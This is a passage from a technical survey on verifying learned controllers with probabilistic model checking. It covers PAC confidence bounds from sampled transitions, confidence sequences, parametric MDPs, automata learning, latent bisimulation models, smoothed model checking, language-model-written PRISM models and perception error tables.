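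The tree comes with no guarantee, so Azeem and colleagues check the Markov chain it induces in the large model. This is easier than solving the MDP because the tree already fixes every choice. The resulting policy was close to the best possible in 13 of 21 test cases, though some of these were easy. For instance, in a model of philosophers who share forks, choosing actions uniformly at random also achieved the maximum probability of 1. The table shows four of the cases at sizes that Storm could still solve.

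| Task | Aim | Best policy | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 philosophers: someone eats | maximise | 1 | 1 |
| 5 network stations: at least one sends successfully | minimise | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 network stations: all send without a collision | maximise | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man: crash within 25 steps | minimise | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The two network tasks show when the tree generalises. A tree learned from two or three stations has no tests for the variables of a fourth or fifth, so it can still control whether one of the first few stations succeeds but cannot coordinate all five. In Pac-Man, a policy for surviving a few steps gives little information about how to survive many. When the rover's transition probabilities changed, the best probability rose from 0.20 to 0.67, but the tree's stayed at 0.20 because it tests only the state.

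The check gives the exact probability for the tree's policy, but only a one-sided bound for the best policy. If a tree reaches a goal with probability 0.05, the best policy does so with probability at least 0.05. In four cases the induced chain was too large to solve, so Azeem and colleagues estimated its probability by simulation. In the 200-step version of Pac-Man, the tree crashes with probability 1.00, and Storm's optimum of 0.55 shows that the policy is bad. In the 300-step version, the tree's probability is again 1.00, but Storm could not find the optimum. An operator would know from the check not to use the tree, but not whether a better policy exists.

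## Confidence bounds when transition probabilities are learned from samples

Most of the methods so far need the environment's transition probabilities. An analyst may have only a list of the system's states and actions and a log of past runs. The analyst can estimate the probabilities from the log, but any finite log can be unrepresentative by chance, so the result holds only with a stated confidence.

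If a neural controller chose the actions during the logged runs, the transition counts directly estimate the Markov chain induced by the controller, without any analysis of the network.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the robot has taken N slow steps and crashed on k of them. The natural estimate of its crash probability p is k/N. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the slow steps are independent draws from one distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

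P(|k/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability γ gives the number of samples:

N = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

To know p to within ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the analyst needs 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400, slow steps. Halving ε requires four times as many.

A model usually has many unknown probabilities, and all their intervals must contain the true values at once. If each of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of missing its true value, 50 will be wrong on average. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so the analyst keeps it to at most 5% by giving each interval an error probability of 0.05/1,000. The formula then requires about 53,000 samples per transition. This is less than three times the earlier number because the error probability γ appears only inside a logarithm.

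Collecting 53,000 visits to a state can take far more than 53,000 runs. If every run begins in the initial state and only one in 1,000 enters the state, once each, 53,000 visits take about 53 million runs. However, a state that runs enter with probability 0.001 under every policy can change the final answer by at most 0.001, so its transition probabilities rarely need the same precision.

Hoeffding's inequality gives unnecessarily wide intervals for rare events, because it allows for a probability near one half, the worst case. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution of the count. For 20 crashes in 1,000 slow steps, the 95% confidence interval is 0 to 0.063 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.012 to 0.031 with Clopper–Pearson.

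### From intervals to a guarantee

Replacing each unknown probability with its interval produces an interval MDP, which a checker solves as before. Suppose that at each step the slow robot crashes with probability between 0.01 and 0.03, keeps approaching with a fixed probability of 0.50, and otherwise reaches the goal. Its probability of eventually crashing is the per-step crash probability divided by 0.50, so it lies between 0.02 and 0.06.

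If every interval contains its true value, the real MDP belongs to the family that the interval MDP describes, so its crash probability is at most the worst case in the family. All the intervals are correct with probability at least 95%, so the final bound holds with at least that probability. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "approximately" refers to the width of the final interval and "probably" to the confidence.

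A 95% confidence level means that up to one log in twenty could give a false bound, and the calculation would not reveal the error. It is not the probability that a run is safe. The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities have not changed since the log was recorded.

The intervals cover every action, so the same data support a bound for any policy, including one the analyst computes afterwards. Simulating complete runs under one controller often takes less effort, but gives a bound only for that controller.

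### Why long runs amplify small errors

The uncertainty of 0.01 in the robot's per-step crash probability became 0.02 in the final answer because the robot takes two slow steps on average and risks crashing on each. Suppose its steps are much shorter, so that at each step it keeps approaching with probability 0.99, reaches the goal with probability 0.0096 and crashes with probability 0.0004. The eventual crash probability is still 0.04, but an average run now has 100 steps. If the analyst knows the per-step crash probability only to within 0.01, it could be anything from 0 to 0.01, and the eventual crash probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

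To recover the earlier precision of 0.02, the analyst has to know the crash probability per step to within 0.0002. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 46 million steps. Simulating complete runs would give the same precision after about 4,600 runs, or 460,000 steps.

Better intervals recover most of this loss, so the choice of statistical method can matter more than the size of the log. With 24 crashes in 60,000 steps, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the per-step crash probability is roughly 0.00026 to 0.00060, which gives an eventual crash probability between 0.026 and 0.060.

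### The first practical methods

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presented the first practical algorithm with PAC guarantees for reachability without a time limit in MDPs. The algorithm can start updating values after a handful of steps, whereas an earlier one needed more than a billion steps before its first update in a toy example.

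The algorithm keeps a lower estimate of the probability of each successor it has seen. To compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, it assumes that the remaining probability leads straight there. For a lower bound, it assumes that the remaining probability never leads there. Suppose an action has led to a dead end four times and to the target once. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. The chance of reaching the target is therefore at most 0.68. With 500 samples, the allowed error falls below 0.05.

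Simulation and calculation alternate, and the simulated runs favour actions that look best under the current bounds. Each new calculation gets half the error probability of the previous one, so the total never exceeds the chosen limit.

Loops need special treatment because a simulated run that circles among a few states may still have an exit. Ashok and colleagues assume a known lower limit, p_min, on all nonzero transition probabilities. If a state and action had an exit, n samples would miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. For p_min = 1/3 and an error probability of 0.1, six samples without an exit are enough to conclude that the state and action have none.

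The algorithm ran on 16 models for 30 minutes each, once given only p_min and once also given the number of successors of each action. The table gives the width of the final interval for six of the models. An interval of width 1 gives no information about the answer.

| Model | States | Number of successors known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
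| Network address assignment | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| FireWire protocol | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

The width was below 0.01 for 15 of the 16 models with the extra information, but below 0.1 for only six without it. The widths of 0 probably come from requirements whose probability is 0 or 1 regardless of the exact transition probabilities, since a finite sample could not otherwise give an exact answer.

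*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the average reward over an infinite run, again assuming only a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure that an operator can stop at any time. After each batch of data, it updates an interval MDP and computes the policy with the best worst-case result. If that result is not good enough, it gathers more runs with an optimistic policy, which would be best if the true probabilities were the most favourable in the intervals. The procedure requires the analyst to know which transitions exist.

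The procedure can use Hoeffding intervals or a Bayesian alternative. (The printed formula for the Hoeffding version divides the width of the interval by the number of transitions, where the proof requires dividing the error probability.) The Bayesian version starts with an interval from L to U that counts as n earlier samples. After k crashes in N steps, it becomes

(nL + k)/(n + N) to (nU + k)/(n + N).

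Here n starts at 10 if the data agree with the current interval and at 5 if they conflict with it, and it grows as data accumulate. The smaller value lets conflicting data move the interval further.

The Bayesian version was the first to find the best policy in all six test environments, but its intervals carry no confidence guarantee. If an interval starts as almost the full range from 0 to 1, observing 200 crashes in 10,000 steps narrows it to between 0.0200 and 0.0210. The typical sampling error of the crash rate is 0.0014, which is more than the interval's width, so the true value will often lie outside it. The intervals do converge to the true probabilities in the long run and are useful for finding a good policy quickly, but they are a poor basis for a safety bound.

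### Checking while the data arrive

Many of these procedures compute an interval and gather more data if it is too wide. A 95% confidence interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance, but these procedures let the data determine when they stop. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They prove that, for the usual kinds of interval and a small enough error probability, there are transition probabilities for which an interval recomputed after every sample is certain to exclude the true value at some point.

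They conclude that this mistake invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work, including the 2022 papers by Agarwal and colleagues and Suilen and colleagues. The 2019 algorithm as published avoids the mistake by dividing the error probability among its calculations, but its code contained a bug in this step, so the widths in the table above may be somewhat too small. The practical effect seems limited. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the published programs with Hoeffding intervals reliably failed, because those intervals are much wider than necessary.

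Dividing the error probability among the checks is correct, but the number of samples needed depends on how it is divided. With an overall error probability of 0.05, if each check gets half the error probability of the previous one, the hundredth check needs about 20 times as many samples as a single planned check for the same precision. If the i-th check instead gets a share proportional to 1/i², it needs 3.6 times as many. Under the halving rule, with checks at regular intervals, the confidence interval's width does not shrink to zero, however much data the analyst collects.

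A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The analyst can therefore check the interval after each sample and stop at any time. The added width is small. For t samples and error probability δ, the width of an ordinary interval shrinks like √(ln(1/δ)/t), and that of the best confidence sequences like √((ln ln t + ln(1/δ))/t). For a million samples, ln ln t is only 2.6.

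One way to build such a sequence uses Ville's inequality, which also underlies the supermartingale certificates of the previous section. To test a candidate crash probability q, the analyst uses the earlier steps to assign a probability to each possible outcome of the next step. Once the outcome is observed, the analyst divides the probability assigned to it by its probability under q, and multiplies these ratios together over all steps so far. If q is the true value, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so the probability that the product ever exceeds 20 is at most 1/20. The analyst can therefore reject any q whose product exceeds 20.

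For example, suppose 1,000 slow steps contain no crash. A simple prediction rule gives "no crash" a probability of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The product of these probabilities is 1/1,001. Under q = 0.01, the probability of 1,000 steps without a crash is 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. The first result is about 23 times the second, so the analyst rejects 0.01. Under q = 0.009, the ratio is about 8, so 0.009 remains possible.

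Kueffner and colleagues also developed a version that tests the probabilities of all successors together, which avoids dividing the error probability among them. They compared 20 methods on 16 models and counted the samples each needed for the required precision. The joint test needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their corrected version of the 2019 algorithm needed 50 times as many. Part of the gain comes from using bounds that are valid after every step, which can direct the next simulated run towards states where more data would help. The experiments assumed that the analyst knows which transitions exist, and used moderately sized models.

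### Parameters shared between transitions

Independent intervals for transition probabilities ignore any parameters that the transitions share. A parametric MDP writes each transition probability as a formula over a few unknown parameters. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The rover's chance of receiving a command is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on its position.

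Suppose the reliabilities are θ₁ and θ₂, and samples from two positions give

0.80 ≤ 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ ≤ 0.84
0.86 ≤ 0.9θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ ≤ 0.90.

At a third position, which the rover has never visited, the chance is 0.1θ₁ + 0.9θ₂. This equals twice the first expression minus the second, so it lies between 0.70 and 0.82. Without the formula, the interval would be 0 to 1.

To avoid the computation needed to model such dependencies exactly, Schnitzer and colleagues find the lowest and highest value of each distinct formula over all parameter values that fit the data. These values define an ordinary interval MDP with narrower intervals. The step loses some precision, but the guarantee remains valid.

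The next table shows 99.9% confidence bounds on the performance of the truly best policy after 100,000 simulated runs. The rover and aircraft values are probabilities, and the others are expected totals. The method in the third column already pools samples from transitions with identical formulas.

| Benchmark | States | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 191,868 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
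| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider | 4,757 | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |
| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | no result in 2 hours |

For the rover, the narrower bounds took 115 seconds to compute, compared with 92 for the separate intervals. Parallel betting has 185,209 distinct formulas, and the method solves two optimisation problems for each. A variant that needs less computation, because it computes a range for each parameter, gave bounds of 25.4 to 31.7 in 11 minutes.

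These gains depend on the formulas being right, and the data can sometimes show that they are wrong. If samples from the rover's third position gave an interval of 0.86 to 0.92, no values of θ₁ and θ₂ would fit all three intervals. With correct formulas, such a contradiction has a probability of at most 0.1% at this confidence level, so it is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong. But wrong formulas don't always produce a contradiction, and the narrow bounds can then be false without warning. Separate intervals are wider but do not carry this risk.

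### Requirements without a time limit

The example by Akshay and colleagues showed that a rare transition cannot be distinguished from a missing one using samples alone. This matters little when the property being checked has a time limit. If a robot has waited 10,000 steps at a closed door, then with 95% confidence the chance that the door opens at any one step is at most 0.0003, so the chance that it opens within the next 100 steps is at most 0.03. But without a time limit, the chance that the door eventually opens could still be either 0 or 1, depending on whether the transition exists.

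Knowing the minimum transition probability, p_min, lets an analyst bound the chance of missing a successor, but a smaller p_min requires more samples. To rule out unseen successors for 1,000 state-action pairs with an overall error probability of 0.05, an analyst needs about 990 samples of each pair if p_min is 0.01, about 9,900 if it is 0.001, and about 9.9 million if it is one in a million. If p_min is set too high, the guarantee no longer holds, because the analyst may stop sampling before a rare transition appears.

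A minimum transition probability is easy to find for some systems. An analyst can read it from a PRISM program without building the states, and chemists often know bounds on reaction rates. For error rates that depend on poorly understood causes, Kueffner and colleagues note the argument that a list of possible transitions is easier to justify than a minimum probability. If the list includes the door opening, the robot eventually gets through with probability 1, and the analyst doesn't need to know how likely the door is to open at each step.

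The 2024 survey by Suilen and colleagues builds this knowledge into its definition of an interval MDP, in which every transition that can occur must have a lower bound above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines what happens without this condition when requirements are written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas describe whole runs, including infinite ones, as in "visit the charging station again and again".

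The paper calls an interval MDP stable if it meets the condition. Whether a policy can satisfy an LTL requirement with probability 1 then depends only on which transitions exist, so the methods for ordinary MDPs still apply. For probabilities below 1, the checker finds the states from which a policy can satisfy the requirement with probability 1, then computes the worst-case probability of reaching them. All LTL requirements can therefore be checked on stable models despite the interval uncertainty.

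If some intervals include zero, the least favourable choice of probabilities can remove transitions, and can remove different ones at different times. The analysis becomes a game between the policy and an opponent who picks the probabilities, and maximising the probability of reaching states where success is certain may not work. In one small example, the best policy for reaching those states does so with probability 1/3, while another policy satisfies the requirement with probability at least 2/3. The opponent can keep the second policy out of those states only by sending it round a loop forever, which also satisfies the requirement.

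The experiments checked a range of LTL requirements on drone and spacecraft models with up to 14.9 million transitions. All the models were stable and came from a method that assumes known linear equations of motion and learns only the distribution of the noise. When the equations are unknown, the abstraction can contain intervals that include zero, and the paper reports no experiments on that harder case.

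The paper also argues that models learned through reinforcement learning are naturally stable, since every transition they include has occurred at least once. But a model built only from observed transitions omits any that have not occurred yet. Its lower bounds above zero show that the observed transitions exist, but the analyst still needs a minimum transition probability or a list of possible successors to rule out others.

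## Learning the states of a model and approximating its answers

The confidence intervals in the previous section require a list of the system's states. An analyst who sees only the system's outputs, such as sensor readings or messages, has to learn the states as well as the probabilities.

### Merging histories that look alike

Carrasco and Oncina published the best-known method, ALERGIA, in 1994. It starts by treating every observed history as a separate state and then merges histories that seem to have the same future.

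Suppose the slow robot reports only "approaching" (A), "goal" (G) or "crash" (C) after each step. Typical runs are AG, AAG, AC and AAAG. The algorithm arranges 1,000 such runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch, and at each node counts how often each report came next.

| History | Runs | Then approaching | Then goal | Then crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 480 | 20 |
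| AA | 500 | 255 | 234 | 11 |
| AAA | 255 | 127 | 123 | 5 |

Two nodes are compatible if they end in the same output, if the frequencies of each next output are close, and if their successors are compatible too. If an output followed f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to the other, "close" means

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side for A and AA is 0.104. The largest difference between their frequencies is 0.012, so the algorithm merges them, and the step from A to AA becomes a loop. It also folds the deeper nodes into the same state. The result is the slow robot's three-state chain, with probabilities estimated from the pooled counts.

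*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to MDPs. Its algorithm, IOALERGIA, learns from runs that alternate between inputs and outputs, and compares two nodes separately for each input. A smaller ε makes the test more tolerant and the model smaller. Mao and colleagues choose ε with a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra states. The merging is greedy because finding an exact solution is NP-hard, according to the review of the field in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026).

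The test can miss differences that matter for safety. Suppose the robot's crash probability is 0.02 on the first step and 0.08 on every later step, while its chance of still approaching stays at 0.50. The difference of 0.06 is below the threshold of 0.104, so the algorithm merges the states. Separating them would take about 3,000 runs. The merged model has an average crash probability of 0.05 per step, which gives the correct overall risk of 0.10. But the model also gives 0.10 for a robot that is still approaching after its first step, when the true risk is 0.16.

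### Hidden states

Mao and colleagues tested IOALERGIA on a simulated three-reel slot machine in which the player chooses which reel to spin. For a game of four spins, about 23,000 runs were enough to learn a model with the correct 437 states. For ten spins, 181,000 runs gave a model with the correct 1,727 states.

They then added a second kind of bar symbol to the middle reel. It looked the same as the first but changed the odds on the other reels. IOALERGIA assumes that the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state, which was no longer true. The four-spin game now had 510 states, but the learned model still had 437. The learned model's overall chances of winning each prize were close to the true ones. With bars on the first two reels and the third not yet spun, the true chance of three bars on the next spin was 0.30, but it was between 0.03 and 0.07 in the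 models learned for games of different lengths.

As in the robot example, the errors cancel out over whole games but not from a particular position. An operator who uses the model to decide what to do next needs the figure for a particular position.

### Choosing which runs to observe

Active learning chooses the inputs, whereas the methods so far learn from whatever the log contains. The classic active learning algorithm, Angluin's L∗, learns a non-probabilistic machine by asking whether the machine accepts a given sequence and whether a proposed model is correct. If the model is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample.

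*L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapted this to MDPs. The first question is now about the probabilities of the next output after a given history and input. In one example, a faulty coffee machine delivers coffee with probability 0.8 after a coin and a press of the button, and otherwise resets. If the button does nothing without a coin, the histories before and after the coin belong to different states, because the same input has different results. After a reset, the button again does nothing, so a history that ends in a reset leads back to the initial state.

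The algorithm cannot get exact answers to such questions from a real system, so it runs tests. It repeats histories for which it has little data and looks for counterexamples by steering the system towards randomly chosen states of the current model, with random inputs mixed in. If it has too few observations of an input, it sends the transition for that input to a "chaos" state, which marks a gap in the model. It normally stops when this state is unreachable and nearly every history fits exactly one state.

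The next table compares active learning with IOALERGIA on four systems with known models. Both methods observed about the same number of outputs. Each probability is the highest that any policy can achieve.

| System | Outputs observed | Event | True | Active | IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 35 states | 3.1 million | goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.231 |
| Grid, 72 states | 3.7 million | goal within 14 steps | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.021 |
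| Slot machine, 109 states | 24.3 million | top prize | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Consensus protocol, 272 states | 0.5 million | processes finish in disagreement | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |

In the grids, the robot observes only the type of terrain, so many cells look the same and can be told apart only by what comes later. IOALERGIA found 21 of the 35 states in the first grid and 31 of the 72 in the second. Its runs used random inputs and averaged about eight outputs, so few of them probably reached the goal. But the choice of runs does not fully explain these results, because IOALERGIA did even worse overall when Tappler and colleagues gave it the runs from active learning.

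The consensus protocol gave the most worrying result. Its two processes are supposed to agree on a value, but under the worst schedule the probability that they finish with one particular disagreement is 0.107. In both learned models this probability is 0. The protocol takes at least 14 steps to finish, while the active learner's runs averaged between five and six outputs, and the learner never reached many of the states. A model checker would have reported the disagreement as impossible, without any warning that the model was incomplete.

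### What convergence in the limit leaves open

Both methods have a convergence result. As the number of runs grows without limit, the learned model has the correct structure from some point on, with probability 1, and its transition probabilities approach the true ones. The result assumes that the system has finitely many states, that it satisfies the condition the hidden bars violated, and that the learner keeps trying every input.

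It does not show whether a given log has reached that point. Tappler and colleagues leave a PAC analysis, which would give an error bound for a finite number of runs, to future work. Their proof is also for a simplified algorithm that uses only random inputs in its tests and never stops, while the experiments used the steered version with a stopping rule.

No finite number of runs can guarantee the exact structure without a lower limit on how much two states differ, because smaller differences take more runs to detect. Mao and colleagues add that convergence holds for LTL requirements but not for PCTL ones, because a PCTL formula can contain a threshold. If the true crash probability is exactly 0.02, the estimate can keep moving above and below 0.02, so the verdict on P≤0.02 may keep changing.

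*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) adds a general state-merging framework that supports probabilistic models to AALpy, a Python library for learning automata. Hudák and colleagues extracted their small controllers with AALpy's version of ALERGIA, but replaced its test based on Hoeffding's inequality with a χ² test, a standard comparison of frequencies. The χ² test separates memory states better but makes the controllers slightly larger.

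### Learned latent models

State merging is unsuitable for a robot whose position and speed are real numbers, because hardly any two histories are the same. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) instead train a neural network to compress each real state into a short string of bits, called a latent state. The same training produces a simpler "distilled" policy that takes only the bits as input, as well as transition probabilities between latent states. The latent states form a finite MDP that PRISM or Storm can check.

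The training data are runs of an existing controller. The network is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress data so that it can reconstruct them.

To measure how much the compression loses, Delgrange and colleagues use bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels, such as "crash", and if every action leads from both to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. A bisimulation distance relaxes this. It is 0 for states that behave identically and grows up to 1 as their behaviour differs more, with later differences counting for less. For a real state s and its latent state φ(s), with both models following the distilled policy, the bound is

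average distance between s and φ(s) ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and L is the transition loss, the average difference between the true and modelled distributions of the next latent state. For each state and action, this difference is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the robot's true probabilities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 and the model's are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, the difference is 0.03.

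The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a target, where arrival after t steps is weighted by γ^t. If L is 0.03, the bound is 0.27 for γ = 0.9 and 2.97 for γ = 0.99. The second bound is uninformative because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1.

The bound requires the system to keep returning to all of its typical states, as it does in tasks that restart after each episode. The latent states must also preserve the labels, so the method reserves some of the bits for the labels. A similar bound for rewards also requires the rewards to lie in a fixed range. Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, not to the original controller.

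The bound is also an average over the states that the distilled policy visits. For two real states with the same latent state, the limit on their distance is this bound multiplied by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s. If it spends a thousandth of its time in each, the factor is 2,000. The bound is therefore weakest for rare situations, which include most accidents.

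### What the bound amounted to in practice

The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the analyst must estimate the loss L from runs. The analyst subtracts the latent model's probability for each observed step from 1, then averages the results. The expected value of this average is at least L. By the paper's formula, an estimate within 0.01 at 99.5% confidence takes about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form requires independent samples. Consecutive steps of a run are not independent, so the analyst would need more data or a different inequality.

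Randomness in the system inflates the estimate. Even a perfect model of the slow robot would have an estimated loss of 1 − (0.50² + 0.48² + 0.02²), or about 0.52, although its true loss is 0. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

They tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The latent models had between 512 and 65,536 states. Without precautions, the network tended to map almost everything to one or two latent states during training. They prevented this partly by showing rarely visited states to the network more often. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the original controllers.

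The estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. Delgrange and colleagues treat these values as limits on the average bisimulation distance, but their formula multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), a factor that exceeds 1 for any γ above 0.5. With a loss of 0.2, the bound is informative only if γ is below 0.83. For γ = 0.8, the bound is 0.8, and a crash ten steps ahead counts only about a tenth as much as an immediate one. So the experiments support the claim that the distilled policies perform well, but they do not provide a useful bound on the probability of a crash. The true loss may be much smaller than the estimate.

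*Deep SPI* (2025) relaxes one of the restrictions. It bounds the error of a latent model for a new policy using states and actions collected by an older one, provided the two policies are sufficiently close. This lets a developer improve a policy inside the model in small steps.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) considers models in which one latent step covers a segment of real steps. It proves that, if the networks can represent the true probabilities, a model at the global optimum of its training objective groups together only histories that behave identically over such segments. Developers usually cannot tell whether training has reached a global optimum, and the theorem does not bound the error when it has not. The 2021 bound is loose but applies to whatever model the training produced.

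### Predicting the checker's answer

Sometimes the analyst has a model but wants the checker's answer for many values of an unknown parameter. Running the checker or a simulator for each value can take too long. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) treats the answer as a function of the parameters and proves that, under mild conditions, this function is differentiable. Simulations at one value therefore give information about nearby values.

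Smoothed model checking runs a few simulations at each of several parameter values and records whether each run met the requirement. It then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to these results. The fitted process predicts the probability of meeting the requirement at values that were not simulated, with error bars. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) examines how to choose the next values to simulate. *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximate fitting method that can handle more parameters and data, and also works with Bayesian neural networks in place of Gaussian processes.

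Bortolussi and colleagues call the original method's error bars statistically sound, but an abstraction is sound in a different sense. The error bars show which values are plausible given the simulations and an assumption about how quickly the function varies. If that assumption is wrong, the true value can lie well outside them.

For example, suppose a counter starts at 50, rises or falls by 1 at each step, and fails if it reaches 100 before 0. If it rises with probability 0.46, it fails about three times in 10,000 runs. At 0.49 it fails in 12% of runs, and at 0.50 in half of them. An analyst who simulates a few hundred runs at each of several probabilities up to 0.46 will probably see no failures. A Gaussian process that assumes slow variation would predict a risk close to 0 at 0.49, with narrow error bars. The approximate fitting in the 2022 version can add further error.

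Such a surrogate is most useful for finding parameter values worth examining. The analyst can then run the model checker at those values instead of relying on the surrogate's predictions.

### Models written by language models

An analyst can also ask a language model to write the formal model from a description in words, instead of learning it from runs. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025), the language model receives examples of correct and incorrect modelling and writes logical facts and rules that cover the initial state, the actions and the rewards. An ordinary program then applies the rules to generate the states one by one and produces a PRISM file. This avoids slips in listing thousands of transitions, but the formal model will still be wrong if a rule is wrong.

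Other tools use language models for related tasks. *VeriPlan* (2025) translates a language model's plan into PRISM and checks it against rules that the user has confirmed. It reports any broken rules to the language model, which revises the plan. *UPPAAi* (2026) connects language models to UPPAAL, a model checker that handles systems with clocks as well as MDPs. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), a language model extracts requirements from text and writes UPPAAL queries for them. A second language model compares the extracted requirements with hand-written ones, which evaluates the requirements but not the system model.

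No published figures appear to exist for how often a language model writes a PRISM model with the right states and probabilities. The nearest measurements concern models without probabilities. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* tested 30 language models on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. In the best results, 26.6% of the specifications were syntactically correct, and 8.6% also passed a model checker. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review, describes a study in which GPT-4 translated diagrams into another modelling language and never produced a model that compiled on the first attempt.

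Current language models would probably do much better, judging by the controllers they wrote in Gross's experiments of November 2026. But a PRISM model that compiles can still be wrong. If a language model writes 0.20 for the robot's crash probability instead of 0.02, and lowers another probability so that the total is still 1, the file will compile but the checker's answer will be wrong. Written descriptions often contain no probabilities, so the language model has to supply them from general knowledge or guess.

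### How much of the guarantee reaches the original system

The four approaches differ in what connects the checker's answer to the original system.

| Approach | Connection to the original system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automata learning | Convergence with unlimited data | No error bound for the actual log |
| Latent model | Estimated error bound for the distilled policy | Too loose in the published tests, and weak for rare states |
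| Smoothed model checking | None beyond that of the model it simulates | Error bars depend on an assumption about smoothness |
| Model written by a language model | None, unless someone tests the model | Unknown rate of errors |

The latent model has the strongest theoretical guarantee, but active automata learning gave much more accurate probabilities on the small systems where Tappler and colleagues could compare them with the true values.

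An analyst can test any of these models against new runs of the original system. The 4,600 runs from the previous section would be enough to check a model's crash probability to within 0.02, but only for the policy used in those runs. Under the worst schedule for the consensus protocol, 27 runs would have had a 95% chance of revealing the disagreement that both learned models missed. But the analyst would have had to know that schedule, and could not have found it using a model that lacks the relevant states.

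## Modelling a perception network by its measured error rates

A camera-based controller acts on a perception network's estimate of the state, not the true state. To include such a network in a model, the analyst needs the probability of each estimate given each true state, and can rarely derive it by proof.

The network in the best-known study of this kind takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The large number of inputs makes the network hard to verify, and nobody has a formal description of all the images it could receive. To prove what it reports when an aircraft is two metres to the left of a centre line, for example, an analyst would need to describe every image the camera could take from that spot, in any light or weather and with any marks on the ground.

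Analysts therefore replace the camera and the network with a single perception model, a table that gives the probability of each report in each true state. They fill in the table by running the network on images whose true state they know.

### From test images to probabilities

Suppose the controller drives the robot slowly when a camera network reports the obstacle and fast when it does not. On 100 labelled images taken during approaches, the network reports the obstacle 90 times and misses it 10 times. A confusion matrix is a table of such counts, with a row for each true value and a column for each reported value. Dividing each count by its row total gives an estimate of α(y | s), the probability of report y in state s.

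The analyst then combines this table with the controller g, which maps reports to actions, and the transition probabilities of the environment:

P(s, s′) = Σ α(y | s) · P(s, g(y), s′),

where the sum runs over the possible reports y. The robot now crashes at each step with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028 and is still approaching with probability 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. Its eventual crash probability satisfies x = 0.028 + 0.45x, so it rises from 0.04 to 0.028/0.55, or about 0.051. A controller with perfect vision that moved fast at random one time in ten would have the same risk.

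The same calculation can also turn a safety requirement into an accuracy target for the network's developers. For a miss rate e, the crash probability is (0.02 + 0.08e)/(0.50 + 0.50e), which stays at or below 0.05 as long as e is at most 9.1%.

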